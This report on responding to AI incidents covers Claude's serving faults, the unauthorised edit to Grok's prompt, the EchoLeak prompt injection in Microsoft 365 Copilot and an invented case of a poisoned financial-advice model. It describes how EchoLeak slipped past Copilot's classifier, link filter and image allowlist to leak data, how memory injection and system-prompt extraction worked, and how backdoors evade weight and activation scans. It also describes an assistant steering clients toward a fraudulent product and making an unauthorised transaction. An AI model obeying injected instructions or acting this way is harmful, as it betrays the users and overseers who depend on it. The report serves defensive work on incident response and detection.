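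Customers learned about the faults in stages. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted on Anthropic's status page on 9 September, listed two resolved faults, evidently the misrouting and the token fault. It did not mention the corrupted text, which engineers had dealt with a week earlier, and it said Anthropic was still monitoring complaints about Opus 4.1. A firm whose product used Opus 4.1 would have had no official explanation for stray Thai characters until the post-mortem appeared.

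### Poisoning as an explanation for Claude's answers

If a responder at such a firm had suspected a poisoned model, some of the symptoms would have fitted. A backdoor might cause foreign characters to appear in otherwise normal answers, and the sticky routing made the problem seem to follow particular users, as if something in their prompts were triggering it.

Other facts pointed away from poisoning. Up to five models had problems within about a month, and an attacker would have had to poison all of them. The corrupted text also appeared only on Anthropic's own service, whereas a backdoor in the weights would normally also be present on Bedrock and Vertex AI. A firm with accounts on two platforms could have compared them, although a rare fault can take many attempts to find. At the August rate of 0.8%, someone who opened a hundred separate conversations had a 45% chance of never reaching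 a wrong server, and even a wrong server might not have produced a visibly bad answer.

Anthropic could tell the explanations apart using the deployment history, a record of which software and settings each group of servers ran, from what hour, and which requests it handled. Neither Anthropic's customers nor their users could see this record. It can be used to identify the change that did the damage, but not why someone made it. A disgruntled engineer could disguise sabotage as a wrong setting, and Anthropic doesn't mention checking for this. Still, sabotage seems unlikely, because the three mistakes were unrelated and one did harm only because of an old compiler flaw.

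Faults like these are also common. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 reports of silent errors in the software that runs language models. The most common symptom, in about 44% of the reports, was text that looked valid but scored lower on standard tests. The causes ranged from the serving program to the low-level code for the chips. When a hosted model gets slightly worse at everything, a serving fault is a better first guess than an attack.

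### An edit to Grok's instructions

Grok replies to people who mention it in posts on X, the social network that Musk also owns. xAI trained the model and wrote the system prompt for the bot on X, so it was both the model provider and the application provider.

xAI put the unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. PST on 14 May 2025, in a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. California was on daylight time, so the change may have come an hour later by local clocks. Investigators have to resolve such discrepancies when they line up logs from several companies. By the afternoon users were sharing bizarre replies, including one that answered a question about a baseball player's salary with an account of white genocide and a South African protest song. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions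 for more than a day before it published its statement late on 15 May.

By then, CNBC had reproduced Grok's behaviour from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025), which made it unlikely that individual users had manipulated the bot. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial argued that someone had changed the system prompt, because a subtler adjustment of the weights would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the prompt, but added that a badly judged round of extra training could have had the same effect.

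Guzdial's first argument is weaker than it looks. In 2024 Anthropic released a demonstration version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything. Its engineers did this by amplifying the model's internal representation of the bridge. The argument about speed is better, but it rules out only training that began that morning, because a company can deploy a model it has already trained within minutes.

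Grok's explanations of its behavior were of little use. Its answer to CNBC on Wednesday was that the circumstances suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data", but an answer on Thursday denied any such programming. Grok also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a purported text of the new instruction. A model can sometimes repeat its prompt accurately, but it can also invent one, as *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* points out. A responder should treat such text as a lead and compare it with the stored prompt.

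Grok's repeated return to one idea without an obvious trigger could have suggested poisoning, and its remark about training data would have strengthened that suspicion. The abrupt start and end of the behavior were evidence against poisoning. Putting the same questions to Grok outside X, where it runs on a different prompt, would have been a useful test, because sound answers there would have made corrupted weights much less likely. The prompt's change history could have settled the question by showing the old text, the new text, the time and the account responsible, but only xAI had it.

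xAI published much less of its evidence than Anthropic did. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had got past the review process, so its account of the mechanism is plausible but its account of who authorised the edit is impossible to check. The gap matters for a second episode. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed this to the same edit. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) considers this possible, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts. But the remarks about South Africa had mostly stopped the day before. To test xAI's explanation, an outsider would need to know exactly when the company restored the old prompt.

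The Decoder also reports that Grok had earlier softened its criticism of Musk and Donald Trump even though, according to xAI, its prompt had not changed. If so, xAI had other ways of steering the bot that a prompt history would not fully capture.

### Why the edit was an integrity incident

On 14 May, someone altered Grok's instructions without permission. Nobody has reported a change to the model's weights that day, but the alteration still compromised the system's integrity because people on X were using the model together with its instructions.

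*System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) formally defines this idea. Let f(s, x) be the model's answer to a user's prompt x under the original system prompt s. An attacker replaces s with s′ without changing the model. The attack succeeds if there is a set of user prompts for which f(s′, x) differs from f(s, x). For Grok, that set was large and included questions about cartoons. The definition shows that a model can give unsound answers even when its weights are untouched. Taken literally, it also covers every useful improvement to a prompt, but an edit is an attack or an incident only if it was made without authority.

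The working definition that NIST and CISA use does not require malice, only that someone acted without lawful authority. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, described one employee's edit to the prompt as a change "they thought would help", and such an edit can still count as an incident. But if the employee had a valid login and permission to edit prompts, breaking an internal review rule may not amount to acting without *lawful* authority. NIST's general definition also includes breaches of security policy, so the Grok edit was plainly an incident by that standard. The case is a good argument for restoring that part of the definition for AI systems.

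Grok's case also differs from Claude's in whether the company authorized the change. Anthropic meant to make the changes that broke its service, so the result was a malfunction. If an xAI executive had ordered the same edit, Grok would have given the same replies, but the edit would have been company policy, however objectionable. An outsider with a stolen employee password could have made the same edit. The prompt history shows only which account made it, so investigators also need login records to establish who was using that account.

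### What the promised controls achieved

xAI announced three measures, which IT-Online quotes in full. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. A monitoring team would also work around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed. Publication had some promise, because in February 2025 users who read Grok's prompt had discovered an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI blamed an employee for that edit as well and reversed it once people pointed it out.

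The measures faced their first serious test less than two months later, when Grok began posting antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI attributed them to an update to "an upstream code path" late on 7 July, so a review confined to prompt edits might not have caught the cause. xAI noticed the replies the next morning but did not pause the bot until the evening. Its engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour, and Willison (2025) reproduces the lines they identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* notes that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which the company updated by hand. An outsider who relied on that history would have concluded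 that the instructions had not contributed to the problem.

Publishing system prompts is still better than nothing, and most companies don't do it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025 and found that only xAI and Anthropic published the prompts for their leading systems. The prompts Anthropic published covered its website and mobile apps.

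In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that this time it could immediately rule out the servers that run the model, but its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first. The causes were a lower default setting for how long Claude thinks, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning in resumed sessions, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only after engineers had removed lines from the prompt one at a time and run a broader set of tests. An approved prompt edit can evidently do damage that is hard to detect, so a company needs to test such edits as well as control who makes them. Anthropic promised wider tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt and tools that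 make the changes easier to audit.

### What a customer can measure

Customers can't read a provider's deployment history, but they can sometimes detect that a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this using only the model's answers. At the lowest temperature, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied and the model switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The tester sends many random prompts three times each, keeps those whose first token varied, and sends them again later to see whether the pattern has changed. Finding these prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services.

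This method would give the software firm in the boiler case a date to raise with the model provider, but not a cause, because it reacts in the same way to new training, a new system prompt and different hardware. It would probably have missed the early misrouting of Claude, since 99 requests in 100 still reached the right servers. It could not help with Grok on X, where users cannot set the temperature.

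Other methods need more access. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of extra training from token probabilities, but only 23% of the services tested on OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, returned them. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the harder case in which only a fraction of requests go to a different model. It looks for individual answers that would be odd coming from the advertised model, rather than a shift across all answers, which honest providers can also cause by changing settings or system prompts.

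*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's answers against a trusted copy that uses the same random seed, so over 98% of tokens should match. For a closed model like Claude, the provider would have to run this check itself. The check might have exposed the token fault early. The paper also illustrates how easily overlapping faults are confused. It attributes the Thai characters to the loss of the most probable tokens, which Anthropic describes as a separate fault, and one of the paper's authors works at Anthropic.

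None of these methods can show whether a change was malicious. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* therefore includes "benign but harmful behavior" in its list of possible causes, so that investigators don't have to assume an attack. Assuming there was no attack is just as risky, particularly if a company lets AI agents sort its complaints. In the *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) experiments, AI agents analysed scientific datasets that researchers had poisoned, and flagged the poisoning in only 6% of 450 runs. When the agents did notice a problem, they usually attributed it to bad methodology.

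## EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have let an outsider steal a company's documents while an employee read an apparently normal answer. Users of Claude and Grok, by contrast, could see that something was wrong. Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can search whatever its user can open, including e-mail, files and chat history. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and it became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711.

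Microsoft was both the application provider and the cloud provider. The language model was OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the account by Aim, which found the flaw. But the weaknesses Aim combined were mostly in the software around the model, so Microsoft could repair them without waiting for another company.

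### How the attack worked

The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking e-mail with instructions for Copilot in its text. The instructions take effect only when the employee asks Copilot a question and its search fetches that e-mail along with internal documents. The model then follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive material in its context and writes it into the web address of a picture. When the program displays the answer, it tries to load the picture, and that request sends the material to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

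Aim got past Microsoft's safeguards at three points. A classifier was supposed to recognise injected instructions, but Aim worded the e-mail as a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing a link. Copilot's page could load pictures only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft service that would forward a request to any address. The e-mail also asked its reader not to refer to it, so Copilot did not name it as a source.

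Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in real use. That is slightly misleading, because only researchers are known to have carried out the attack. Commenting on Ravia's article, Willison (2025) says he had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products, although those relied on the user clicking a link.

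### Repair and disclosure

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft soon after finding it. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Gruss said the whole process took five months, which he considered very long for such a flaw, and that some of that time was spent finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them. A company could avoid some of that delay by deciding in advance who handles reports of prompt injection.

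Aim waited until Microsoft had fixed the flaw before publishing. Microsoft's advisory of 11 June, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high. The difference could matter to a security team that reserves its fastest response for critical flaws, but in this case Microsoft told users that they did not need to take any action. The company described the flaw as "fully mitigated" and marked it as not exploited. In a statement to Goldman, a spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the issue so that Microsoft could address it "before our customers were impacted".

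### What customers could find out

Microsoft contained EchoLeak about as well as possible by changing its own servers, which protected every Copilot customer before Aim published the method. With software that customers run themselves, each customer has to install the patch, and attackers can study the patch and target those who are slow to install it.

"Not exploited" in an advisory usually means that the vendor knows of no exploitation, but the spokesperson implied that there was none. Microsoft did not explain in either the advisory or the statement which records it had searched or how far back they went. The claim may well be true. In the final version of the attack, the stolen data passed through a Microsoft service, so Microsoft was better placed than anyone to look for it, provided that it had kept the logs. A customer's firewall would probably have recorded only a connection to Microsoft,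 which would look normal in an office that uses Microsoft software.

Customers can have even less evidence to investigate. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a malicious e-mail could make the tool search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the customer's browsers and computers might hold no trace of the request because it left from OpenAI's servers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Nobody has reported real victims of ShadowLeak either.

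A Copilot customer who wanted to check Microsoft's assurance did have some records to search.

| What the investigator wants to know | Around the time of EchoLeak | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who used Copilot, and when | Audit log | Audit log |
| Which files and e-mails Copilot read | Audit log, with gaps until August 2025 | Audit log, with an identifier for each item |
| Whether Microsoft detected an injection | No such field in the earlier documentation | A flag for each item that Copilot read |
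| What the user asked and Copilot answered | Compliance records in the user's mailbox, or a programming interface for past interactions | Microsoft's tools for legal searches and for overseeing the data that AI uses |

An early version of Microsoft's *Audit logs for Copilot and AI activities* lists the user, time, application and files involved, but no warning of an attack. A later version adds a flag for suspected jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to talk a model out of its restrictions, and a third version, later still, adds a flag for prompt injections. The versions are undated, so customers may already have had the jailbreak flag in June 2025. That flag would have been of little use against EchoLeak, because the employee's question was innocent.

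The best approach at the time was probably to start with the mailboxes. Once Aim had described its e-mail, a customer could search for similar messages from outside the company, check in the audit log whether Copilot had read any of them, and retrieve Copilot's answers to look for web addresses containing company data. This would find people who had closely copied Aim's method, but it would miss an earlier attacker who had worded the e-mail differently, or any e-mail no longer in the mailbox.

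The second step was also less reliable than customers knew. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without any mention of that file in the audit log. Asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough to cause this, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same fault a year earlier. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test a few days later and found that the log named the file (*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, 2025).

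Aim's e-mail also contained an instruction for Copilot not to cite the e-mail as a source. Korman tested files rather than e-mails, so the log might have recorded Aim's message. But an investigator in June 2025 who found no record of the e-mail in the log could not safely conclude that Copilot had never read it.

Microsoft told Korman that it would neither issue a CVE number for the audit fault nor notify customers. It first explained that CVE numbers are for flaws that require customers to act, although EchoLeak had received one without requiring customer action. It then said it had rated the audit fault "important" rather than "critical". For incident response, a CVE number seems more useful for the audit fault than for EchoLeak. Customers could do nothing about EchoLeak by the time they heard of it, but if they had known about the audit fault, they could have reopened old investigations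 or at least stopped treating their logs as complete.

The records have improved since then. According to Microsoft's current documentation, the audit log can include the identifier of each e-mail Copilot tried to read, whether it succeeded, and whether Microsoft's software detected an injection in the e-mail. In June 2026 Microsoft published a playbook for investigating Copilot, in which investigators establish who used it and when, then what it read, and then consider the security warnings. The audit log still does not contain the full text of questions and answers. TechInformed reports that the playbook refers investigators to separate tools for that text. The complete procedure also requires licences for several Microsoft security products, which a small company may not have.

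According to the playbook, a jailbreak flag is a possible sign of an attack, not proof of one. The absence of an injection flag is even weaker evidence that no attack occurred. EchoLeak worked because Microsoft's classifier did not recognise the e-mail as malicious, so if the flag had existed in early 2025, it would probably have shown no injection. An investigator should therefore review everything Copilot read from outside senders, whether or not Microsoft's software flagged it.

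### When the vendor does not accept the report

The response to EchoLeak was slow but went fairly well, because Microsoft agreed that the flaw was a vulnerability and controlled the parts that needed changing. Responding to a similar attack on the boiler maker's assistant would be harder, because the model provider, the software firm and the cloud provider could each make a valid point without solving the boiler maker's problem. The model provider could say that every language model sometimes follows instructions in text it should only read. The software firm could say that the boiler maker had asked for an assistant that reads customers' e-mails, and the cloud provider could say that its machines had worked normally.

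Aim's accounts conflict on whether a setting could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, none could have. In *EchoLeak*, Aim Security instead blames Copilot's default configuration and mentions that customers can tell Copilot to ignore outside e-mail. Reddy and Gujral refer to reports that Microsoft's patches introduced such an option, which might explain the contradiction. If the option existed earlier, Microsoft could have treated the flaw as a configuration problem and just told customers to use the option. Microsoft was right to patch the flaw instead, since few customers would change a default setting to guard against an attack they had never heard of.

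In January 2026 Microsoft rejected reports about Copilot from the security researcher John Russell. Among other things, he had made Copilot reveal its system prompt, bypassed a file upload restriction by encoding the files, and run commands in the sandbox, the isolated area where Copilot executes code. Microsoft closed all four of his cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion. TecnetOne says Microsoft's test is whether someone has clearly crossed a security boundary, such as the one between one user's data and another's. Russell counts any manipulation of the assistant beyond its intended limits as a security problem. He also reported that Anthropic's Claude refused the same requests, which suggests that a vendor can prevent at least some of this behaviour.

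Microsoft's reward programme for reporting AI flaws likewise excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, and attacks that only reveal the system prompt. There is a good case for these exclusions, because tricking Copilot into displaying its instructions does not expose a colleague's e-mail, and investigating every such trick would leave a security team less time for flaws like EchoLeak.

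However, the test works badly for attacks that combine several weaknesses. Aim's attack needed both a gap in a link filter and a service that forwards requests, though neither leaks data by itself. A vendor that closes a report because the finding is harmless alone should keep the report on file and check whether later findings make the weakness dangerous.

Under the same rules, researchers are supposed to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. It is often unclear whether a prompt injection flaw belongs to the model or the application, because the application gives the model the attacker's text and the model follows it. HackingPassion adds that in the same month Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models by default in Copilot for most business customers. A researcher may now have to choose between Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. If each company sends the report to another, customers get no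 CVE number, notice or date for a fix. They may first hear of the problem from the researcher's blog, and would then do best to assume that the behaviour is permanent and restrict what the assistant can access.

Other researchers have had similar replies. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an executive complains that AI vendors almost always told the company's researchers that the flaws they found were outside the scope of the vendors' security programmes. The essay proposes dividing responsibility by type of product, as cloud providers already do. The vendor of a finished chatbot would be responsible for its interface and servers, and an organisation that builds its own agent would be responsible for the agent's design. For assistants connected to other software, such as Copilot, the vendor and customer would share responsibility, with the customer managing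 the connections. This division wouldn't settle who should have stopped Copilot from reading a stranger's e-mail alongside confidential files.

### What eradication can mean

A filter that blocks Aim's e-mail would be the nearest equivalent to deleting malware, but an attacker can make the same request in another language or tone, or within a message about an unrelated subject. Ravia adds that few good collections of real injections exist for training a classifier. Even a filter that caught every known message would leave the underlying weakness, which Gruss described to Goldman as the use of trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'". If responders replay the original e-mail after the fix and nothing leaks, they still don't know whether a reworded version would work.

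Microsoft gave a later Copilot leak a severity score of 9.3 in October 2025, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), and disclosed another in June 2026 in its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Its public description of each is a single sentence about injected commands, so customers cannot tell whether an old attack path reopened or researchers found a new one.

More detail is available about a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, that let an attacker put instructions into a form. The security firm Capsule reported it in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. According to Claw Times, Capsule disclosed in April that data could still get out after the patch.

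Willison's analysis of EchoLeak offers a more realistic aim. This kind of leak needs an assistant that has access to private data, reads text an attacker can influence, and has some way to send data out. If responders remove any one of the three, the assistant may still obey the attacker but can't deliver the data. (It can still give the employee false answers, so this solves only the problem of theft.)

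One defense is to limit the data that the assistant can use at any one time. Reddy and Gujral recommend access rules based on where a text came from, so that an e-mail from outside never enters the same prompt as internal documents. An employee could then ask Copilot about a customer's complaint or about the contract, but could not have it compare the two, which is the sort of task companies buy it for. They also suggest marking outside text and instructing the model not to obey it. This preserves more of the product's usefulness, but it relies on the model to follow that instruction, and the attack works by getting the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead.

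Blocking the routes by which data can leave Copilot usually disrupts users less. Few employees need Copilot to display images from unknown websites, so the application provider can block those images, along with outside links. It also has to check every approved site for services that forward requests elsewhere, since EchoLeak depended on one. Blocking these routes seems the best first step, although it protects only against routes that somebody has already identified.

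The third option is human approval. Capsule had found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", and it made human confirmation the default when an agent acts by e-mail. An employee who sees that the agent is about to send a customer list to a stranger can stop it, provided they still read each message after approving many others. Confirming e-mails would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left when Copilot's window automatically loaded an image.

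Responders also have to remove the attacker's text, which may be in places besides the inbox. Researchers at the security firm Varonis found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the instructions survived password changes, ended sessions and re-enrolled devices, which are among the usual remedies for a hijacked account. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026. In the meantime, a team that reset a victim's password would also have needed to clear Copilot's memory.

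## A poisoned fine-tuned model investigated by three parties

In the Claude, Grok and Copilot cases, the models' weights were apparently sound, and the problems were in the software, instructions or documents around them. Corrupted weights are harder to investigate, and there is hardly any public record of a company doing so. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, by Ali Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun (August 2026), works through an invented case, so they could decide what each investigator would find.

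A financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant bought from another company. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, a record of each client's past conversations and a tool for making transactions. Other software checks the transactions against the firm's policies. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. The cause could also be a corrupted document in the retrieval store, a prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on transactions.

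### What each party finds

The firm, the model provider and a regulator investigate separately. The firm has grey-box access (logs and prompts), the provider has white-box access (weights and training data), and the regulator starts with only black-box access (inputs and outputs). The regulator's level of access would rise if it obtained the weights. Many real investigators would fall between these levels, for instance with the weights but no training data.

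| Phase | Firm (grey-box) | Model provider (white-box) | Regulator (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Logs, prompts, client conversations, retrieval store, tool calls, policy checks | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Reported answers and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preservation | Freezes the retrieval store, exports logs with hashes and times | Copies and signs the weights and data | Keeps transcripts and the reported version number |
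| Analysis | Finds that the suspect document alone does not cause the steering | Traces the steering to poisoned training examples | Shows a pattern of harmful advice but not its cause |
| Confidence | Medium | High | Low |

The firm works mostly by elimination. It replays clients' questions against the parts it controls and finds that the suspect document does not reproduce the bad advice and that the policy checks ran as configured. That leaves the model as the most likely source, but the firm cannot look inside it. The regulator builds a surrogate, a substitute model that imitates the assistant's recorded answers. A surrogate copies a pattern whether it came from the weights or from a hidden instruction, so it cannot show which was responsible. The firm then files an incident report that combines its own findings with the provider's and gives a confidence level for each claim.

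Grading each claim separately is sensible, but some of the grades are debatable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give low confidence to the externally observed behaviour because the model has since changed. But the firm has the original conversations, so the assistant's steering of clients is probably the best-established fact in the case. It is unclear why the assistant did so and whether the present version would do it again.

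If the firm's policy checks worked as configured and still let an unauthorised transaction through, the configuration was wrong. The firm can correct it the same day, whatever the provider later finds about the model.

The scenario leaves out the cloud provider. If an intruder had replaced the weights after training, the training data would be clean and tracing it would not reveal the cause. Before spending weeks on the training data, the model provider should therefore check that the hash of the file in service matches the hash of the file it released.

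### Model version attestation

By the time the regulator asks for access, the provider has updated the model, which makes the regulator's investigation harder than it needs to be. As a remedy, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an answer and the model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. They describe this as a missing capability. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but does not define such a mechanism.

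The provider could attach a signed record to each answer, containing hashes of the weights, system prompt and settings. The application provider would add hashes of the retrieved passages. The firm would store the records, and the regulator could later demand the file that matches a hash. This works only if the provider keeps old weights, because they cannot be recovered from a hash.

A signature also proves only that the provider made a statement at a certain time. In the Claude case, routing software sent requests to the wrong servers, and a record written before routing would have named the intended server. The server that produces the answer should therefore also write the record. Even then, an outsider would have to trust the provider not to falsify it, or rely on hardware that can attest to the software it is running.

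### Tracing an answer to training examples

The provider's strongest evidence comes from training data attribution, which traces an answer recommending the fraudulent product back to the training examples that led the model to give it. Retraining the model without each example in turn, to see whether the answer changes, would take far too long, so engineers estimate the effect of removing each one. Many methods use gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the output. An example receives a high score if training on it moved the weights in a direction that makes the bad answer more likely.

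Such scores can fail on backdoors because a poisoned example may look almost the same as a clean one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested this with 5,000 training examples, 5% of them poisoned. Existing gradient-based methods did poorly, but the paper's method, which instead uses gradients of the model's internal representations, identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

A real attacker might manage far less than 5%. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a code-completion model on 80,000 clean files, typically with 20 poisoned examples hidden among them. Their tool, CodeTracer, starts from one insecure suggestion reported by a user. A separate language model describes the flaw, ignoring details such as variable names. CodeTracer then searches the training files for snippets similar to the faulty code, and the language model decides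 which of the closest matches contain the same flaw. The tool doesn't need gradients, which companies seldom keep. The researchers report high accuracy and few false accusations across ten kinds of attack, including two designed to evade it.

CodeTracer assumes that the provider kept its fine-tuning data, that users report honestly, and that the model was clean before fine-tuning. It looks for training examples that resemble the bad output, which suits insecure code better than financial advice, because the adviser's training data might contain hundreds of honest recommendations worded much like the fraudulent ones.

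Different attribution methods can also point to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their preferred claim. The provider in the scenario would probably rather blame an outside data supplier than its own staff, and the regulator cannot repeat the analysis. It would help if the provider named at least two methods before running them and let an independent examiner see the results.

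Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that attribution gives indicators and not automatic proof of a cause, which does not fit well with the high confidence in their scenario. A further experiment could justify that confidence. The provider would repeat the fine-tuning twice from the same starting point, once without the suspect examples and once without an equal number of randomly chosen ones. If the steering disappears only when the suspect examples are removed, they very likely caused it. Fine-tuning usually takes little enough compute to make this practical.

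### Comparing weights and probing activations

The provider also has the base model from before fine-tuning, so it can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. For each layer, the paper's weight-based method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and extracts the main directions of change. It then converts each direction into a ranked list of words using a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a change in the middle of the network affects the output. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

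With the best lens, a word naming the backdoor was among the first ten words listed in 11 of 12 settings, all based on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers knew which word to look for, while an ordinary auditor would have only the lists, so this isn't a detection rate. But the provider in the scenario would know the name of the fraudulent product, so the method may be more useful after an incident than before one.

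The name could still rank highly for innocent reasons, such as complaints about the product in the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, which showed that two apparent detections were false positives. The provider should train such controls too, because a comparison with the base model alone shows everything the model learned in fine-tuning, most of which was intended.

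An attacker can defeat these methods in different ways. Rearranging the model's internal units hides a backdoor from the weight comparison. Training the model with a penalty for ordinary answers that differ from the base model's hides the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs. No single method withstood both. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found the same weakness in tests on two small models. Its method, which reads the weights without running the model, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors but in none of 16 when the attacker adapted, which the attacker could do with no downside.

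But these evasions require control over the training process or the finished file. Someone who has only slipped bad examples into the adviser's training data cannot rearrange the model's units. The evasions are a greater danger to a company that downloads an already fine-tuned model from a stranger.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Some of these probes were trained without knowledge of the trigger.

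A probe can react to the backdoor only if somebody runs the model on an input that triggers it. Perhaps nobody has such an input before an incident, but afterwards the clients' conversations probably contain one, even if no one has recognised it. The firm has those conversations and the provider has the weights, so they have to work together to run the probe on the conversations.

A feature that distinguishes triggered prompts may not show how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into separate features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the switch, but suppressing others reduced it. Engineers therefore have to test the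 effect of disabling a feature before they treat it as the cause.

Internal signals can also help with containment. *LoRAScan* (2026) checks for spikes in the activations of a fine-tuning adapter (a small set of added weights) and rejects suspicious prompts. In tests on nearly 25,000 prompts, it blocked 98.5% of the backdoored ones and let through 96.6% of the clean ones. At that rate, the adviser would refuse about one legitimate question in 29, which a firm might accept as a short-term measure but probably not for a year.

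### Scanning for an unknown backdoor

The methods so far need a bad answer, a clean base model or a prompt that contains the trigger. A scanner from Microsoft needs only the suspect model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the observation that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning data especially well. It works in four steps:

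1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 settings for how it chooses words. A poisoned model often recites some of its poisoned examples.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each candidate in front of simple questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the candidate almost separately from the question, its answer may become less random, or the answer may differ sharply from the normal one.
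4. It compares answers with and without the ten best candidates, and flags the model if the difference is large enough.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13, so a company that scans hundreds of downloaded models should expect to investigate some clean ones.

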